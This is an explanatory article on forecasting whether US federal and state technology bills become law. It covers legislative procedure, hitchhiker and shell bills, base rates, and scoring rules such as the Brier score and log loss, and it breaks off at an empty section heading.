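# Forecasting whether technology bills become law

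## How a bill becomes law and how a forecast of it is scored

A legislative forecast is an estimate of the probability that a bill will become law, usually by a stated date. Lobbying firms, advocacy groups, political scientists and traders on prediction markets (exchanges where people bet on future events) make such forecasts about bills in the US Congress and the fifty state legislatures. Most of these bills fail. Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress and about 300 become law, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. Technology bills, including bills on artificial intelligence (AI), go through the same procedure as bills on farm subsidies or veterans' housing. Because a bill can stop at any stage, a forecaster needs to know the procedure first.

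### The stages in Congress

The Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, describes the usual order of events in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, which receives a number beginning with H.R. in the House or S. in the Senate. The bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which the member introduced it. The Speaker of the House refers a House bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it, while the Senate nearly always sends a bill to one committee.

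Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair decides which ones get attention. A committee may hold a hearing, where agencies, companies and advocates testify, but a bill can advance without one. A bill advances through a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill, or recommend it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority for the bill, so a scheduled markup is evidence that the committee will vote to report it.

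A reported bill is not guaranteed floor action, meaning consideration or a vote by the full chamber. In the House, majority-party leaders choose what comes up. They bring most bills to the floor under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. For most of the rest, the Rules Committee writes terms of debate for the particular bill, and a simple majority can then pass it. In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. Either every senator consents to a plan for handling the bill, or its supporters need cloture, a vote to limit debate that usually takes 60 of the 100 senators and several days of floor time. A single objecting senator can therefore make a minor bill take up more floor time than the leaders want to give it.

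The other chamber then considers the bill, often starting again in committee, and both chambers must pass identical text. According to the Congressional Research Service, the second chamber accepts the first chamber's wording in most cases. Otherwise the two trade amendments or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group from both chambers that negotiates one version. Members often introduce a companion bill, a matching bill in the other chamber, so that both chambers can start work at the same time. Only one of the pair can go to the president, so the other is recorded as having failed even when its sponsors get everything they wanted.

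The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law without a signature, though in certain cases where Congress has adjourned, it dies instead (a "pocket veto"). Congress can override an ordinary veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, but rarely does.

Bills take many different paths through these stages, so it is hard to count the ones a bill has left. The Sunlight Foundation's *How 60,000 bills tried to become law* describes an attempt at something like this, which traced every change of status for 60,001 bills across five Congresses. Leaders rushed some bills through, others moved back and forth between the chambers, and Congress passed a few again after a veto.

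### How the states differ

State legislatures follow the same outline on tighter calendars, except that Nebraska has only one chamber. According to Ballotpedia's *State legislative sessions*, 46 legislatures meet every year, and Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. New Mexico's 2026 session lasted 30 days. Sessions in Michigan, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania run to the end of December, according to MultiState's *2027 Legislative Session Dates*, a lobbying firm's calendar.

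Many states also set a crossover deadline, the date by which a bill must pass its first chamber. Some states have carryover, which keeps a bill alive from the first year of a session to the second. MultiState counts 23 carryover states, but its *2026 Legislative Session Dates* puts the figure at more than half the states, so a forecaster should check each state's rule. According to the California Globe, a California bill from the first year must leave its house of origin by January 31 of the second year, and the legislature cannot waive that date.

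Other deadlines have exceptions. Iowa's leaders can revive a bill that missed a deadline by sending it to an appropriations or tax committee, where the deadlines do not apply. Governors' powers also vary by state. In most states a bill becomes law if the governor takes no action on it, but MultiState lists eleven where the governor can kill a bill by leaving it unsigned after the legislature adjourns. Idaho's legislature cannot override a veto issued after adjournment, whereas Louisiana and Vermont are among the states that require a session to consider overriding such vetoes.

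### What counts as passing

"Will this bill pass?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether the bill with this number becomes law. The second is whether its text becomes law, on its own or in a vehicle (a bill likely to pass, such as the annual defense bill, to which members attach other measures). The third is whether the policy takes effect by any route, including a rival bill or an agency rule.

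A bill's text can become law under another bill's number. In the 1960s Senator Abraham Ribicoff's bill on motor vehicle safety, S. 2231, stalled in committee. The committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, then introduced S. 3005, which took over much of Ribicoff's language, and steered it into law as the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Act of 1966. A bill can also become law after Congress replaces its text. Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, points to H.R. 3590, a short bill about housing taxes for service members that became the 906-page Affordable Care Act, and H.R. 34, a tsunami warning bill that became the 21st Century Cures Act. A forecaster who predicted that the housing bill would fail would have been wrong about H.R. 3590 but right about the original proposal.

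Political scientists call a bill whose text becomes law inside another bill a hitchhiker. Hitchhikers make up about half of all bills that become law, according to LegBranch's report on research by Casas, Denny and Wilkerson. The published version of that research, *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), adds that more Senate bills become law inside House laws than on their own. Among Senate bills that got past the committee stage, the number that became law inside larger packages rose from 36 in the 2017–2019 Congress to 102 in the 2021–2023 Congress, according to *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024).

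Any such count depends on how much of a bill's text must become law for the bill to count. Casas and colleagues counted only complete bills. GovTrack, a website that follows legislation, used a threshold of about a third of a bill's provisions. This raised its count of successful bills for 2015–2016 by roughly three quarters, based on the figures in Free Government Information's *How a complex network of bills becomes a law*. A forecast of whether a bill's text will become law needs to state such a threshold.

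A hypothetical bill shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that in February 2027 a House member introduces H.R. 900, which would require developers of large AI models to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Imagine replaying that Congress, which ends in January 2029, a thousand times. The counts below are made up, and each replay is counted in at most one row.

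| What happens before the Congress ends | Replays out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| H.R. 900 becomes law with its own text | 18 |
| H.R. 900 becomes law, but with unrelated text in place of its own | 2 |
| The Senate companion becomes law with the same text | 10 |
| The text becomes law inside the annual defense bill | 32 |
| A differently worded law creates the same duty | 30 |
| The Commerce Department imposes the duty under powers it already has | 70 |

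The numbered bill becomes law in 20 replays, a probability of 2%. Its text becomes law in 18 + 10 + 32 = 60 replays, or 6%. Adding the last two rows to these 60 gives 160, but the policy is not in force in all of them, because a late starting date or a court order can mean that the text passes but the duty has not begun when the Congress ends. If that happens in 10 replays, the policy is in force in 150, or 15%. Someone betting on a contract that names H.R. 900 needs the 2% figure, while a company deciding whether to build a reporting system needs the 15%.

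All three numbers also depend on the deadline. The chance that the text passes by the end of 2027 might be 1%, because that date falls before the 2028 defense bill. With no deadline, the chance for the text climbs above 6%, since sponsors can introduce it again. Volden and Wiseman found that many House-passed bills that cleared a Senate committee and then died on the Senate floor went on to pass in later Congresses. The chance for H.R. 900 itself stays at 2%, because its number expires with the Congress. But nobody can ever mark a forecast wrong if it has no deadline. Even a few days can matter. If Congress finishes a bill in the last week of December, the president's ten days run into January, and a question that closes on December 31 may resolve "no" for a bill that becomes law a week later. Pending bills also cause trouble in counts of past cases. Their outcomes are not yet known, which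 statisticians call censoring, and a researcher who counts them as failures will make passage look rarer than it is.

### Base rates, conditional probabilities and log-odds

After fixing the event and the date, the forecaster looks for similar past cases, called the reference class. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. If the reference class is 100 technology bills from earlier Congresses and 4 of them became law, the base rate is 4%.

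Suppose committees reported 10 of the 100 bills, and 3 of those became law. One of the other 90 also became law, by skipping the committee stage. The conditional probability of passage given a committee report is the share of reported bills that passed, which is 3 in 10, or 30%. Of the 4 bills that passed, 3, or 75%, had a committee report, and a reader may mistake this figure for a reported bill's chance of passing.

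The committee report moved the estimate from 4% to 30%, a gain of 26 percentage points. Adding 26 points to every reported bill would be a mistake, since a bill already at 80% would land on 106%. Forecasters avoid this by working in log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 4% is odds of 4 to 96, and its log-odds are −3.18. Committees reported 3 of the 4 bills that became law (75%) and 7 of the 96 that failed (7.3%). The ratio of those two rates is about 10.3, and its natural logarithm is 2.33. Adding that to −3.18 gives −0.85, which converts back to 30%, the same as the share of reported bills that became law (3 of 10). The same evidence would raise a bill's probability from 50% to 91%.

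### Why accuracy misleads

In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that he made 2,803 forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Two months after Finley published the results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. That constant forecast would have scored higher than Finley's despite missing all 51 tornadoes, 28 of which Finley had caught.

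Accuracy is a poor way to score forecasts of bills because so few become law. Nay observes that a model always predicting "not enacted" would have been right about 96% of the bills in Congress from 2001 to 2015, while missing every law. Accuracy counts every probability below 50% as a "no", so forecasters don't score better for distinguishing a bill with a 1% chance of enactment from one with a 30% chance. Nearly all the useful work in this field is in that range.

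Two other scores use the probabilities themselves. Write $p_i$ for the forecast on bill $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the bill became law and 0 if it did not. The Brier score over $N$ bills is the mean squared difference:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Log loss is the other. The formula appears in this form in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), a paper about loan defaults, which are also rare:

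$$LL = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Lower is better for both. The minus sign keeps the logarithmic score from being negative, since the logarithm of a probability is never positive. If a bill becomes law, the logarithmic penalty for its forecast is $-\ln p_i$, which is 0.69 for a forecast of 50%, 4.6 for 1%, 6.9 for 0.1%, and infinite for 0%.

Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, works out the expected Brier score for a single event with true probability $q$ and forecast $p$. It comes to $p^2 - 2pq + q$, which rearranges to

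$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first part comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when $p = q$.

The table compares three forecasts of the 100 bills. The first gives every bill a 0% chance of becoming law, the second gives every bill the base rate of 4%, and the third gives 30% to the 10 bills that committees reported and 1% to the other 90. The table also shows AUC, the probability that a forecast ranks a random bill that became law above a random bill that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

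| Forecast | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" | 96% | 0.0400 | infinite | 0.50 |
| Flat 4% | 96% | 0.0384 | 0.168 | 0.50 |
| 30% or 1% | 96% | 0.0309 | 0.116 | 0.84 |

These forecasts have the same accuracy. Their Brier scores differ, though "never" and the flat 4% score almost the same because squaring makes small errors near zero even smaller. Log loss is much more sensitive to differences between probabilities near zero. Raising "never" to 0.1% on every bill lowers its log loss from infinity to 0.277, still far worse than the flat forecast, while its Brier score barely changes. This matters in practice for anyone building a model. One of Nay's models, which read only the titles of bills, had an infinite log loss because it gave probabilities of exactly 0 and 1.

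A Brier score of 0.0309 is hard to interpret without the score for always forecasting the base rate. The usual way to compare the two is the Brier skill score, $1 - BS/(b(1-b))$, where $b$ is the base rate. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) applies it to weather. The last forecast in the table has a skill score of about 0.20, a 20% improvement on forecasting 4% for every bill, and "never" has a skill score of −0.04. The 20% overstates the forecast's skill because its 30% and 1% probabilities come from the same bills used to test it. A fair test would apply those probabilities to the next 100 bills.

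A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 30% of the bills given a 30% chance should pass. Calibration is worth checking, but a forecaster can be calibrated and still know nothing about individual bills. The flat 4% forecast is perfectly calibrated here. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else is less well calibrated, because one in five front-runners won rather than one in ten, but it is plainly more useful. The Brier score correctly rates the second forecast as better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

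Brier scores from different sets of bills can't be compared. On floor votes with a true 50% chance of passing, even a perfect forecaster would expect a score of 0.25, more than six times that of someone who gives every newly introduced bill a 4% chance of becoming law. Averaging the two kinds of question together is also misleading, because the close votes dominate the average. In an example from Paleka and colleagues with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 rare events, a forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly still scores worse than one who is only somewhat better than chance on the coin flips.

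The record of outcomes can be wrong too. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated method of settling forecasting questions, so if 4% of bills become law, there could be as many errors as laws. Such errors are likely when a bill's text passes inside a larger bill, such as the defense bill, because a database that tracks bill numbers will record the original bill as a failure. One miscoded outcome in a set of 100 bills can change which forecaster scores better. If a forecaster gives a bill a 0.1% chance and the record wrongly shows it as enacted, the forecaster's average log loss rises by 0.069, which is more than the gap between the flat 4% forecast and the one that used the committee reports.

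## Finding the base rate in Congress

Congresses are numbered and last two years. The 118th sat from January 2023 to January 2025, and the 119th runs until January 3, 2027. The simplest base rate for a bill is the number of laws a past Congress enacted divided by the number of bills its members introduced. In the 118th, members introduced 10,564 bills in the House and 5,649 in the Senate, and 274 became law, according to Oregon Catalyst's *How effective are Oregon's members of Congress?* That gives a base rate of 1.7%, or about one bill in 59.

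| Congress | Introduced | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111th (2009–2011) | 11,081 bills | 383 | 3.5% |
| 115th (2017–2019) | 13,556 bills and resolutions | 443 | 3.3% |
| 118th (2023–2025) | 16,213 bills | 274 | 1.7% |
| 119th (2025–2027), unfinished | 14,757 measures by about June 2026 | at least 111 by November 20, 2026 | about 0.8% so far |

*Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) gives the counts for the 111th Congress, and GovTrack gives those for the 115th. For the 119th, the U.S. Senate's *Commonly Searched for Legislation (119th Congress)* lists a law numbered 119-111, so Congress had enacted at least 111 laws by the page's last update. The number of bills introduced comes from *Legislation Success Rates* on congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker, but the tracker's success rate of 0.05% would mean about seven laws. Public laws are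 numbered consecutively, so anyone can check a published rate against the latest law's number.

The rate has fallen partly because Congress passes fewer laws. It averaged about 828 per Congress in the 1950s and 355 across the five Congresses before the 118th, according to Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024). Laws have also grown longer. The average public law ran to 2.5 pages in 1947–1948 and 5.3 pages in 1973–1974, according to Brookings (2024). Roll Call's *What if Congress is actually getting stuff done?* (2022) reported that the 116th Congress (2019–2021) enacted more pages than any other since 1947.

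Members also introduce more bills. In the 118th Congress, House members introduced more than 10,000 for the first time since the Carter administration. In the Niskanen Center's *Five lessons for lawmakers from Trump I*, Volden and Wiseman link the increase to members noticing that proposals can become law inside larger packages. If they are right, some of the fall in the enactment rate comes from bills whose sponsors never expected them to pass alone, so the fall doesn't show that proposals in general have half the chance they had in 2009.

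### Where bills stop

GovTrack sorts the 13,556 measures of the 115th Congress by how far each had got when the Congress ended. It lists 443 that became law, 758 resolutions that passed, and 867 measures that got a vote but did not become law. These groups don't overlap, but readers can easily mistake them for successive stages. That would wrongly imply that 6.4% of measures (867) got a vote, 87% of those (758) passed, and 58% of those (443) became law.

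The counts in Volden and Wiseman rule out this reading. In that Congress, more than 700 House bills reached the Senate and the Senate sent roughly 240 of its own bills to the House, so over 900 bills passed at least one chamber, which is more than the 867 that supposedly got a vote. GovTrack's three groups are separate and together contain 2,068 measures, or 15% of the total. The other 85% never got a vote. Excluding resolutions, 443 of the 1,310 measures that got a vote became law, or 34%. The misreading correctly suggests that most measures die without a vote, but it makes the later stages look much too easy. A forecaster who gave every House-passed bill a 58% chance of becoming law would be overestimating its chances by a factor of about two.

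The House passed 8.2% of its bills and joint resolutions in the 112th Congress, 11.3% in the 113th and 13.5% in the 114th, according to Brookings' *House Workload, 80th-113th Congresses, 1947-2014* (2017). Volden and Wiseman followed House-passed bills through the Senate in the next three Congresses. In each, 28% became law under their own bill numbers, and another 7% to 12% became law as part of other measures. The Senate took no action on 56% to 61% of them.

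House bills that clear a Senate committee become law far more often. Excluding those that became law inside other measures, about 82% of them became law in the 115th Congress and 90% in each of the next two. A Senate committee's decision to take up a House bill is therefore much stronger evidence that the bill will become law than the House vote is.

About 550 Senate bills per Congress got past the committee stage. Around 40% of these died on the Senate floor, compared with about 25% of House bills at a similar point in the House. The Senate sent some 45% to the House. Of those, 55% became law under their own numbers in the 115th Congress, 46% in the 116th, when different parties controlled the two chambers, and 64% in the 117th.

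### Resolutions and post offices

Only bills and joint resolutions can become law, but many trackers also count simple and concurrent resolutions, which only express an opinion or settle Congress's own business. Adding the 758 passed resolutions to the 115th Congress's laws raises its success rate from 3.3% to 8.9%. The Congressional Research Service's historical table in *Congressional Statistics* (Manning, 2005) avoids this problem by counting only bills and joint resolutions as introduced. The table also includes private laws, each of which benefits a particular person or organization. Congress enacted 1,103 of them in 1949–1950, so comparing early totals with recent ones requires separating private laws from public ones.

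Counts from the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 show how much resolutions can affect a base rate. For the 118th Congress, Rogers (2025) counted 636 successful measures, of which 431 were resolutions. In a December review of the 119th's first year, Rogers (2025) reported 274 successes from 11,815 bills, or 2.3%. The 118th also ended with 274 laws, but a large share of the 119th's total was ceremonial measures such as commendations. The defense act that became law later that month was Public Law 119-60, so at most 59 of the 274 successes were laws, a rate of no more than about 0.5%.

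Some laws are ceremonial too. Thirty of the measures the 118th Congress enacted named post offices, and excluding them lowers its enactment rate from 1.7% to about 1.5%. Separating contested bills from uncontroversial ones makes a larger difference. Roll Call's *Number of Laws Congress Enacts Isn't the Whole Picture* (2014) reports that 118 of the 142 laws the 113th Congress had enacted by August 1, 2014 first passed the House under suspension of the rules, which needs a two-thirds vote. Only 24 laws in 19 months passed another way. A technology bill that splits the parties should be compared with those 24, so the overall base rate is probably too high for it.

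### Unfinished counts and the end of a Congress

By spring 2024, 0.37% of the bills introduced in the 118th Congress had become law, according to a calculation by Quorum, a lobbying software company, reported in HuffPost's *Less Than 1% Of Bills Introduced This Congress Have Become Laws*. The final rate was more than four times as high. Quorum's figure was accurate at the time, but using it as a base rate ignores censoring, because thousands of bills could still pass.

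Even counts from the last days of a Congress can be far below the final total. New Hampshire Public Radio's *The next Congress will face an urgent to-do list* (2024) put the 118th Congress's total at 106 laws in early November 2024. Quorum's count was still below 150 in late December, according to The Minnesota Sun's *118th Congress Passed Fewest Laws in 36 Years*. The final total was 274. Congress passes many bills just before it adjourns, the president has ten days to act on each, and published counts can lag behind the signatures.

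Scaling up a partial count is risky. *2023 congressional recap* (Howerter, 2024) reports that the 118th had enacted 34 laws after one year, and its final total was eight times that. Quorum counted 85 laws after the 117th's first year, and the final total of 365 was only about four times as high. If the 119th finishes the way the 118th did after early November, its 111 laws will become about 290, or close to 2% of the measures introduced, but this projection is based on only one earlier Congress.

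Other Congresses also enacted many of their laws in their final months. Quorum's *115th Congress On Pace to Enact Most Bills Since 2008* (2018) reports that the 115th Congress had enacted 169 laws by the end of April 2018. Its final total was 443, so 62% came in the last eight months. Excluding ceremonial laws, Pew Research Center found that each of seven Congresses enacted between 39% and 59% of its laws in its last five months.

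This affects how quickly a forecaster should lower the estimate for a bill that hasn't moved. In early November 2024, with two of the 118th Congress's 24 months left, about 16,100 bills were pending, and about 168 of them, or 1.0%, still became law. Reducing the 1.7% base rate in proportion to the time left would have given each a 0.14% chance. The average bill had a better chance of becoming law in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress, than in most of the preceding two years. But a bill that had already passed a chamber had a much better chance than one that had never left committee.

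Lawmakers commonly attach other bills to spending bills during lame-duck sessions, but Congress often doesn't pass the spending bills until after the session ends. Legis1, drawing on a Congressional Research Service report covering 1994 to 2025, counts 51 regular spending measures enacted before lame-duck sessions, 49 during them and 84 afterwards. If a bill was meant to be attached to one of those 84, a sponsor would have had to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

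### Sponsors and cosponsors

Political scientists often compare sponsors using the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which the Center for Effective Lawmaking, run by Volden and Wiseman, calculates for every member of Congress. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Methodology* describes five counts for each member: bills introduced, bills that received committee action, bills that got beyond committee, bills that passed the member's chamber, and bills that became law. Each count gives a commemorative bill a weight of 1, a substantive bill 5, and a substantive bill that drew significant attention 10. If $w_{is}$ is member $i$'s weighted count at stage $s$ and the chamber has $N$ members, the score is

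$$LES_i = \frac{N}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\frac{w_{is}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{js}}$$

The average score is 1. Suppose all the laws sponsored by the House's 435 members have a combined weight of 1,000. Sponsoring one ordinary substantive law adds (435/5) × (5/1,000), or about 0.44, to a member's score at the last stage. A law naming a post office adds about 0.09.

Members of the majority party, committee and subcommittee chairs, and senior members get higher effectiveness scores, according to the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Being an Effective Lawmaker* (2024). The Center therefore compares each member's score with the one that seniority, party status and chairmanships would predict, and rates the member "above expectations" if the score exceeds the prediction by more than 50%. A chair's high score is useful evidence that their next bill will advance, but it isn't a passage rate, because introducing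 more bills raises a member's score even if none of them advances.

Counts of laws are a better measure of the party gap. In the 111th Congress, minority-party Republicans held about 41% of the seats but sponsored only 8.7% of the laws that Wilkerson and colleagues did not class as minor. If members of both parties introduced bills in proportion to their seats, a Democratic bill was about seven times as likely to become law as a Republican one. But that Congress had an unusually large majority. In the Senate from 2017 to 2021, minority Democrats had the highest average effectiveness of any minority party in 50 years, and from 2019 to 2021 one of them, Gary Peters of Michigan, had the chamber's highest effectiveness score.

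Support from both parties helps majority and minority sponsors about equally, in both chambers. According to the Niskanen Center essay, opposing-party members make up about a quarter of the cosponsors on an average House bill and a third on a Senate bill, but usually more than 40% for the most effective lawmakers. Quorum found that nearly 4% of bills with both Republican and Democratic cosponsors had passed Congress by April 2018, already above the 3.3% of all measures in that Congress that eventually became law. Part of this association must be selection, since uncontroversial bills attract cosponsors easily. Forecasters can still use it, but an advocate who recruits two more cosponsors may not get the same effect.

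### Bills that become law inside other bills

In 2014 the Washington Post reported that Representative Robert Andrews had proposed 646 bills and passed none, the worst record in 20 years. *Why bill success is a lousy way to keep score in Congress*, an article by political scientists at Good Authority, disputes that measure. It shows that Andrews's bill on military purchasing, H.R. 5013, closely matched a title of H.R. 6523, the annual defense law. Andrews estimated that about 110 of his ideas had become law this way, in other members' bills.

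Finding these hitchhikers requires comparing the text of every bill with the text of every law. Wilkerson and colleagues did this for the 111th Congress by adapting an algorithm that biologists use to align genetic sequences. They looked for shared "policy ideas", defined as provisions that give someone legal authority or impose a legal duty. They split 28,891 versions of bills into 119,704 distinct sections, since a section usually contains one proposal. This produced 7.2 billion possible pairs, so they compared only the pairs that shared several ten-word sequences, about 1.6 million.

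The Smith-Waterman algorithm then looked for the best-matching passage in each pair. It fills in a table in which $H(i,j)$ is the best score of any match ending at character $i$ of one section and character $j$ of the other:

$$H(i,j)=\max\{0,\; H(i-1,j-1)+W(X_i,Y_j),\; E(i,j),\; F(i,j)\}$$

$W$ is 2 if the two characters match and −1 if they differ. $E$ and $F$ are the best scores for matches ending in a gap, where one section has text that the other lacks. Opening a gap subtracts 5 from the score, and each character in the gap subtracts 0.5. The zero allows a match to start anywhere, so the method can find a passage that two sections share even if everything else in them differs.

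The researchers set a threshold score of 1,046, which takes 523 matching characters in a row, or roughly 90 words. If a committee deletes a 20-character phrase from the middle of a provision, the score drops by 15, which eight more matching characters offset. The algorithm found a provision on break time for nursing mothers even though it filled only 59% of a section in the original bill and 55% of one in the final law.

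Much legal wording is boilerplate, such as a standard requirement to send Congress a report. Annotators labeled 3,400 of the closer matches to separate boilerplate from real policy, and judged that only about 16% contained a shared idea. After a first model removed likely boilerplate, the alignment score found 97.3% of the shared ideas, but only 65% of the matches it flagged were real. The researchers improved the boilerplate filter before producing their main results. Even a real match does not prove that the bill that became law borrowed from the other, since it may have influenced the other bill, or both may have copied an earlier one.

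For the 111th Congress, they found 2,474 shared ideas linking 779 introduced bills to 136 laws. About 7% of the bills introduced had at least one idea in a later law, twice the share that became law under their own bill numbers. One shared section is a lenient test, and the figure may include some false matches. It also leaves out areas such as tariffs and public lands, where bills are too alike for the method to work. Republicans sponsored about a fifth of the 779 bills, compared with 8.7% of the laws. Under the same assumption about introductions as before, the majority's advantage shrinks from about sevenfold to less than threefold.

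Casas and colleagues used a stricter test, looking for complete bills inside laws across two decades, and found that hitchhikers make up about half of successful bills. Their study left out bills that passed in a later Congress, so it misses some successes. According to LegBranch, counting hitchhikers doubles the number of members with at least one success, and the added members are more often in the minority or without a leadership post. Floor time is scarce, and leaders tend to use it for their own bills. The Constitution also requires revenue bills to start in the House, so a senator's tax proposal has to be added to a House bill.

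*Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, compared bills with laws over 30 years and found that bills increasingly become law inside other measures, and now do so more often than on their own. But among Senate bills that got past committee in the 117th Congress, 29% became law on their own and 18% inside another law. These findings can both be true if many of the bills enacted inside other measures never get out of committee themselves. When a committee ignores a bill, a forecaster should be slower to rule out its text becoming law than to rule out the bill itself passing.

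If at least half of successful bills become law as part of other bills, the 118th Congress's 274 laws imply at least 548 successes, or about 3.4% of the bills introduced. This estimate is rough, partly because a text search can count one proposal twice when a House bill and its Senate companion both match a provision in a law. Counts by bill number instead undercount successes.

Undercounting is worst in Congresses that pass very large laws, as Washington Monthly points out, so counts of laws understate how much more some Congresses achieve than others. In a recent example from the Senate's list, three laws contained at least eleven of the twelve regular spending bills for fiscal 2026. The House's defense spending bill, H.R. 4016, advanced but has no law number because Congress enacted defense spending through H.R. 7148.

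Attaching a proposal to a larger bill does not guarantee that it passes. In December 2024 congressional leaders put together a stopgap spending bill of nearly 1,550 pages, with additions on health care, US investment in China and a football stadium in Washington, but Congress passed a shorter version. Some of the discarded measures passed separately and others did not, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). Late changes can also help a proposal. Gelman's study of seven landmark laws found that about 15% of the ideas entered at the end of the process, and that ideas usually waited on Congress's agenda for only a few years.

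### Shell bills and credit for sponsors

A shell bill, the reverse of a hitchhiker, is one whose number becomes law with different text. The Affordable Care Act is the best-known case. In 2009 three House committees worked on a health care bill, H.R. 3200, and the House passed its successor, H.R. 3962, that November. Two Senate committees reported their own bills, S. 1679 and S. 1796. Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid instead took H.R. 3590, a House-passed bill on housing costs for service members, and replaced its text with a health care plan. The Senate passed the bill on December 24.

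Democrats then lost their sixtieth Senate seat. The House accepted H.R. 3590 unchanged in March 2010 to avoid sending it back to a Senate that could block it. Congress made 55 pages of changes through H.R. 4872, a budget bill that opponents could not filibuster. The Senate later reused H.R. 3962, the House's original health care bill, for unrelated policies.

A database that tracks bills by number counts H.R. 3590, which became the Affordable Care Act, as a success for its sponsor, Charles Rangel, although he had little to do with the final text. It counts the four main health care bills as failures. Wilkerson and colleagues matched 312 of the law's 432 substantive sections to 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law on their own. A set of nursing home provisions matched a bill by Republican Senator Charles Grassley, who voted against the law. The Congressional Research Service's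 list of related bills omitted Grassley's bill and included two on mortgages for service members, so using the list can't replace comparing the text.

Since the 117th Congress, the Center for Effective Lawmaking has given sponsors credit when another member's law includes a substantial part of their bill. It measures overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct five-word sequences that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Used alone on whole documents, this measure would miss most bills enacted as part of larger ones, because ten pages copied word for word into a thousand-page law would score about 1%. The Center therefore adds criteria for bill length, introduction dates and companion bills. A sponsor whose bill qualifies gets credit for moving beyond committee, passing the chamber and becoming law, even if the bill itself never advanced.

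According to the Center for Effective Lawmaking (2025), Representative Sam Graves, chair of the House transportation committee, received credit this way for a 2023 aviation bill that became law largely within a stopgap spending act. The change has had little effect on the scores overall. The old and new scores correlate at 0.90 for the 118th House and 0.98 for the Senate, so a sponsor's record with separate bills is also a reasonable guide to success with hitchhikers.

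The table below gives rates for different starting points and events. "Own number" means that the numbered bill itself becomes law, and "either way" adds bills whose text becomes law inside another measure. Ranges show the lowest and highest rates for a single Congress.

| Where the bill is | Event | Rate | Congresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced in either chamber | Becomes law, own number | 1.7% | 118th |
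| Introduced in either chamber | Becomes law, either way | at least 3.4% (rough estimate) | 118th |
| Introduced in either chamber | At least one of its ideas appears in a later law | 7% | 111th |
| Introduced in the House | Passes the House | 8–14% | 112th–114th |
| Passed the House | Becomes law, own number | 28% | 115th–117th |
| Passed the House | Becomes law, either way | 35–40% | 115th–117th |
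| Passed the House and cleared a Senate committee | Becomes law, own number | 82–90% | 115th–117th |
| Senate bill past the committee stage | Becomes law, own number | 21–29% | 115th–117th |
| Senate bill past the committee stage | Becomes law, either way | 31–47% | 115th–117th |
| Senate bill passed by the Senate | Becomes law, own number | 46–64% | 115th–117th |
| Pending at any stage in early November of the election year | Becomes law before the Congress ends, own number | 1.0% | 118th |

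## Finding the base rate in a state legislature

States enact a larger share of their bills than Congress does, but the share varies so much by state that a national average is little help in forecasting any one bill. *2025 State Sessions Recap* (Stowe and Xu, 2025), a report from the bill-tracking company FiscalNote, found that Colorado enacted 539 of the roughly 730 bills its members introduced in 2025, or 74%. Minnesota enacted 41 of the 10,947 bills before its legislature in 2024, or 0.37%, according to Quorum figures published by Governing. On those figures, a Colorado bill was about 200 times as likely to become law as a Minnesota one.

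*2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026), FiscalNote's next annual count, covers every state up to August 17, 2026. The table gives a selection.

| State | Bills counted | Introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2026 session | 626 | 436 | 69.7% |
| Virginia | 2026 session | 2,178 | 1,121 | 51.5% |
| California | Introduced in 2025, still in session | 2,247 | 777 | 34.6% |
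| Texas | 2025 session | 7,274 | 1,206 | 16.6% |
| New York | Introduced in 2025 | 16,078 | 1,428 | 8.9% |
| Massachusetts | Introduced in 2025, still in session | 9,957 | 178 | 1.8% |
| Minnesota | Introduced in 2025 | 6,939 | 78 | 1.1% |

### Why published averages disagree

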